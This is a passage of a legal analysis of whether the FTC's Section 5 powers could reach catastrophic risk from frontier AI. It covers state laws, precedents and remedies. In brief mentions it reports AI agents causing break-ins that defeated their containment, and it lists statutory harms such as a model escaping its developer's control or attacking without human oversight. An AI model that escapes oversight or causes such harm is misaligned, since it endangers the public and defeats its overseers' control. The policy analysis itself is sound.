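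The FTC can issue a subpoena without accusing the recipient of breaking the law. The request for marketing materials suggests that the staff are considering a deception charge, and the questions about safeguards would be relevant to a charge of either deception or unfairness. Curi also reported that Ferguson had echoed other officials' view that companies should not release AI systems that aren't safe, which does not suggest that the Commission will hold back from enforcement.

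If the Commission does allege unfairness, it could point to harm that has already happened, which it could not do in *Rytr*. However, a break-in at another technology company is not automatically an injury to consumers. The staff would have to show that the agents exposed people's data or interrupted a service they relied on, or were likely to do so. The incidents could also be indirect evidence of a larger danger, as near misses are in aviation. They show that a company's containment can fail, so a judge should give less weight to a safety report that assumes it will hold, but they do not establish how often such a failure would kill anyone.

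### The proposed statement on accuracy

The Commission's most general proposal about AI in 2026 concerned political bias. On 1 July it published a draft policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the draft to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's outputs because of state law.

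The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on a theory of deception. Consumers expect an AI system to try to be accurate, so a company that secretly steers the system's answers toward an ideological goal may mislead them, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The agency accepted that a company might avoid the problem by being truthful about the aims of its model.

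Both commissioners voted to publish the draft, and the FTC took comments until 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the comments as being processed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Groups with different politics criticized the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that Section 5 was "not a blank check" for policing algorithmic speech, although it shared the agency's dislike of a patchwork of state laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself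 the arbiter of truth.

The draft has little to do with catastrophe, but it shows why the FTC often prefers to allege deception rather than unfairness when it can. Suppose a company promises that its bioweapon filter is always on, but the filter is off for a tenth of its customers. The Commission could prove deception without estimating the chance of an epidemic or weighing the filter's cost.

Deception charges are also clearly limited, because a company that openly says it has no filter has deceived nobody. Anthropic, for example, has already warned investors about "existential risks to humanity". If deception were the only charge available, a developer could keep an unsafe practice and change how it describes it. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether developers keep the safety commitments they made at the White House in September 2026, but those commitments don't cover companies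 that never made them.

### Aerosol sprays and the question of who should act

In note 15 of its 1980 Policy Statement, the FTC said that its action "might not be appropriate" if a matter of health and safety was within another agency's primary jurisdiction.

The Commission showed similar restraint toward a danger to the whole planet when it refused the petition on aerosol propellants. Scientists had warned in 1974 that fluorocarbons, the propellant gases in many spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The Commission left the subject to the bodies already studying it.

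This is a reasonable precedent for leaving AI catastrophes to others. The FTC employs lawyers, economists and some technologists, but virologists mostly work elsewhere. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). PYMNTS reported that he rejected that role unless Congress directed otherwise, and meant to use the agency's existing powers against deception and harm.

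The comparison has an important weakness. The FTC could leave fluorocarbons to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, which had the power to ban most uses of them in aerosols and did so in 1978. No federal agency has a comparable statute for frontier AI models in general. The closest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force that Ferguson co-chairs. Curi reports that in October 2026 the task force announced an industry-wide mandate for companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. But the president, not Congress, created the task force, and it is not an agency with primary jurisdiction in the sense of note 15.

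If the FTC did not act, it would therefore leave a gap. Note 15 gives the Commission a reason not to use authority it has, and that reason disappears if nobody else can act. But the gap does not expand the FTC's powers, so the Commission must still satisfy Section 5(n).

### California and New York write their own thresholds

Two states have passed laws aimed directly at catastrophic AI risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful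 human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban, largely adopted California's approach, and set the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

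| Law | Harm covered | Level of risk | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(n) | "Substantial injury" | "Causes or is likely to cause" | Do not engage in the practice |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" | Do not deploy the model |
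| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |

The table shows how a legislature can avoid the difficulties of the unfairness test. Neither state used the word "likely". California also asked whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, so it didn't have to decide whether an attacker could have used a competitor's model instead. Its definition covers deaths and injuries whether or not the victims were consumers.

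#### Are these laws public policy?

Section 5(n) lets the Commission use "established public policies" only as supporting evidence, and the Policy Statement sets two conditions. The policy should appear in a formal source such as a statute, as these policies do. It should also be widely shared, "and not the isolated decision of a single state". These policies come from two large states, so they are not the decision of a single state, but two is a small minority of the fifty.

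The laws' requirements are a bigger problem for the Commission. SB 53 is good evidence that legislators consider an AI disaster possible and grave. But a developer can comply by describing its precautions, following its own description and reporting what goes wrong, so the law would do little to show that leaving out a particular filter is wrong. A company could also argue that New York's lawmakers considered forbidding unreasonably risky releases and changed their minds. The FTC could answer that legislators drop provisions for many reasons, including a governor's objections, so the amendment is little evidence of whether such releases are harmful.

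Federal policy also points the other way. The executive order behind the accuracy statement concerned federal preemption of state AI laws, and JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* notes that it came as state legislatures were becoming more active on AI. An executive order is not one of the formal sources that the Policy Statement lists, but since June 2026 a president has been able to replace commissioners who ignore his policies. Under the Policy Statement, the Commission may still act when public policies conflict if it has "strong evidence of net consumer injury", so it would have to prove its case without much help from policy.

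#### Do they show that general law falls short?

A company could draw the opposite lesson, that legislators would not have written special laws if a general ban on unfair practices already covered the danger. Wyndham argued similarly in 2015 that it would have been strange for Congress to pass several specific laws on data security if the FTC already had power over the subject. The Third Circuit rejected this argument because the later laws did things that Section 5 did not, such as requiring the FTC to make rules where it had only been allowed to, or letting it act without proving substantial injury.

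That answer is consistent with the state laws too. Section 5 does not require any developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident within days, so California had reason to pass SB 53 even if the FTC could already sue over a missing filter. A judge also can't learn what Congress meant by "likely" in 1994 from a state legislature's opinion in 2025. But the state laws do show that lawmakers who wanted to cover improbable disasters used words other than "likely."

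### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a court might reject the FTC's reading of Section 5 even if it were plausible. The doctrine applies when an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for such a claim. The EPA had relied on an old and rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The justices thought it unlikely that Congress had delegated such a decision in vague language, particularly since it had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. They also doubted that the EPA had the relevant expertise.

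An FTC order that kept frontier models off the market would invite the same objections. It would affect one of the country's largest industries under a 1914 statute that the agency had never used this way. The company's lawyers would quote Ferguson's statement that Congress had not given the Commission power to regulate AI.

The major-questions objection is much weaker against a narrow case. The Commission has sued companies over poor security for two decades, and it would claim little more power by ordering one developer to restore one filter than it claimed against Wyndham. Whether a case raises a major question depends on what the agency is trying to control, so a lawsuit does not raise one merely because the defendant is large.

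A rule for the whole industry deals best with a risk that many developers share, but the broader the rule, the more it resembles the EPA's plan. Rulemaking is also slow. The FTC must have reason to believe that an unfair practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule, and it must offer an informal hearing at which interested people can dispute the facts. A lawsuit against one company avoids those obstacles but leaves an attacker free to use another company's model.

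### What an order could accomplish

Since the 2018 *LabMD* decision, the Commission has had to consider whether its orders are specific enough to enforce. An order to "maintain adequate safeguards" would probably be too vague. "Do not offer this model without a filter for requests about making pathogens" is more specific, but a filter that stopped only one such request in a hundred would comply. The Commission could add a test, such as requiring the filter to block 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. That order would be enforceable, but a developer could tune the filter to those requests while users found others that got through.

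Any precise standard would also become outdated quickly, because developers now release new models every few months. The Commission can change an order if the facts change, but it must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing unless the company consents.

A ban is the easiest order to write. The Rytr order was clear because it barred the company from selling a service for generating reviews. Holyoak objected that this removed the honest uses along with the dishonest ones. An order forbidding a developer to release a model at all would be just as clear, but the FTC would have to justify a much larger loss of benefits.

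#### Enforcement after a catastrophe

After a disaster, the FTC could do very little. It could order the company to stop, which would protect people from the next disaster, but getting money for the victims would be harder. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades the agency also used it to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not allow this. Another section does, but only if the Commission proves dishonest or fraudulent conduct, as it would have had to do to win refunds in *Orkin*. PYMNTS reports that Meador argued at the April 2026 hearing that the lack of monetary remedies limits the agency's ability to compensate consumers.

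Restoring those remedies would not solve the problem for the largest harms. Take the earlier safeguard worth $2 billion a year to society, which lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic by 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and would have to surrender all of it if the epidemic happened. The safeguard saves the company only

$500 billion × 1/10,000 = $50 million a year

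in expected liability. If it costs $1 billion a year, a company that cared only about its own finances would leave it out, although society would gain twice what it cost. Larger penalties would not help, since nobody can take more from a company than it has.

The FTC would do better to act before the release. Section 13(b) allows it to seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in principle it need not wait for anyone to be hurt. It would still have to persuade a judge that the release would meet the unfairness test.

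The FTC generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first unfair practice, only for breaking a rule or an existing order. In 2025 the maximum was about $53,000 per violation, and each day a company continues to disobey an order counts as a separate violation. If a developer ignored an order to restore its filter for a year, and a court counted only the days, the penalty would be about $19 million, far less than the $1 billion it had saved. A court could instead count each customer as a violation, which might make the total many times larger, and it could also order the company to comply.

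### A statute written for the unforeseen

Defenders of a broad reading can reply that all these objections would have been just as strong against earlier uses of Section 5. Congress left the word "unfair" open so that it would cover new practices. The Policy Statement quotes a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, which denied that Congress had meant to confine the forbidden methods to "fixed and unyielding categories". The company in that case sold children penny candy in packages that worked as a lottery, with coins hidden in a few pieces. The Court let the Commission forbid this practice even though Congress had not mentioned it.

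Nobody in 1914 could have imagined hackers either, yet the Third Circuit accepted that a hotel company's poor cybersecurity can be unfair. If Congress had to pass a new law for each new technology, consumers would have no protection until it acted, and AI changes faster than most technologies. Ferguson relied on the same idea when he said that existing law was enough, for now, for AI agents.

This is a good answer to the objection that Section 5 cannot apply to frontier models because Congress never mentioned them, but it does not address the word "likely". The conferees of 1914 left the list of unfair practices open, but in 1994 Congress limited what the Commission could add to it, and the limit applies equally to candy, hotels and AI. In the earlier cases, the children who bought the candy were certain to lose their pennies more often than not, and hackers had already robbed Wyndham's guests.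 A judge could agree that releasing a model without a filter is the sort of new practice Congress wanted the Commission to reach, and still ask how probable the injury was.
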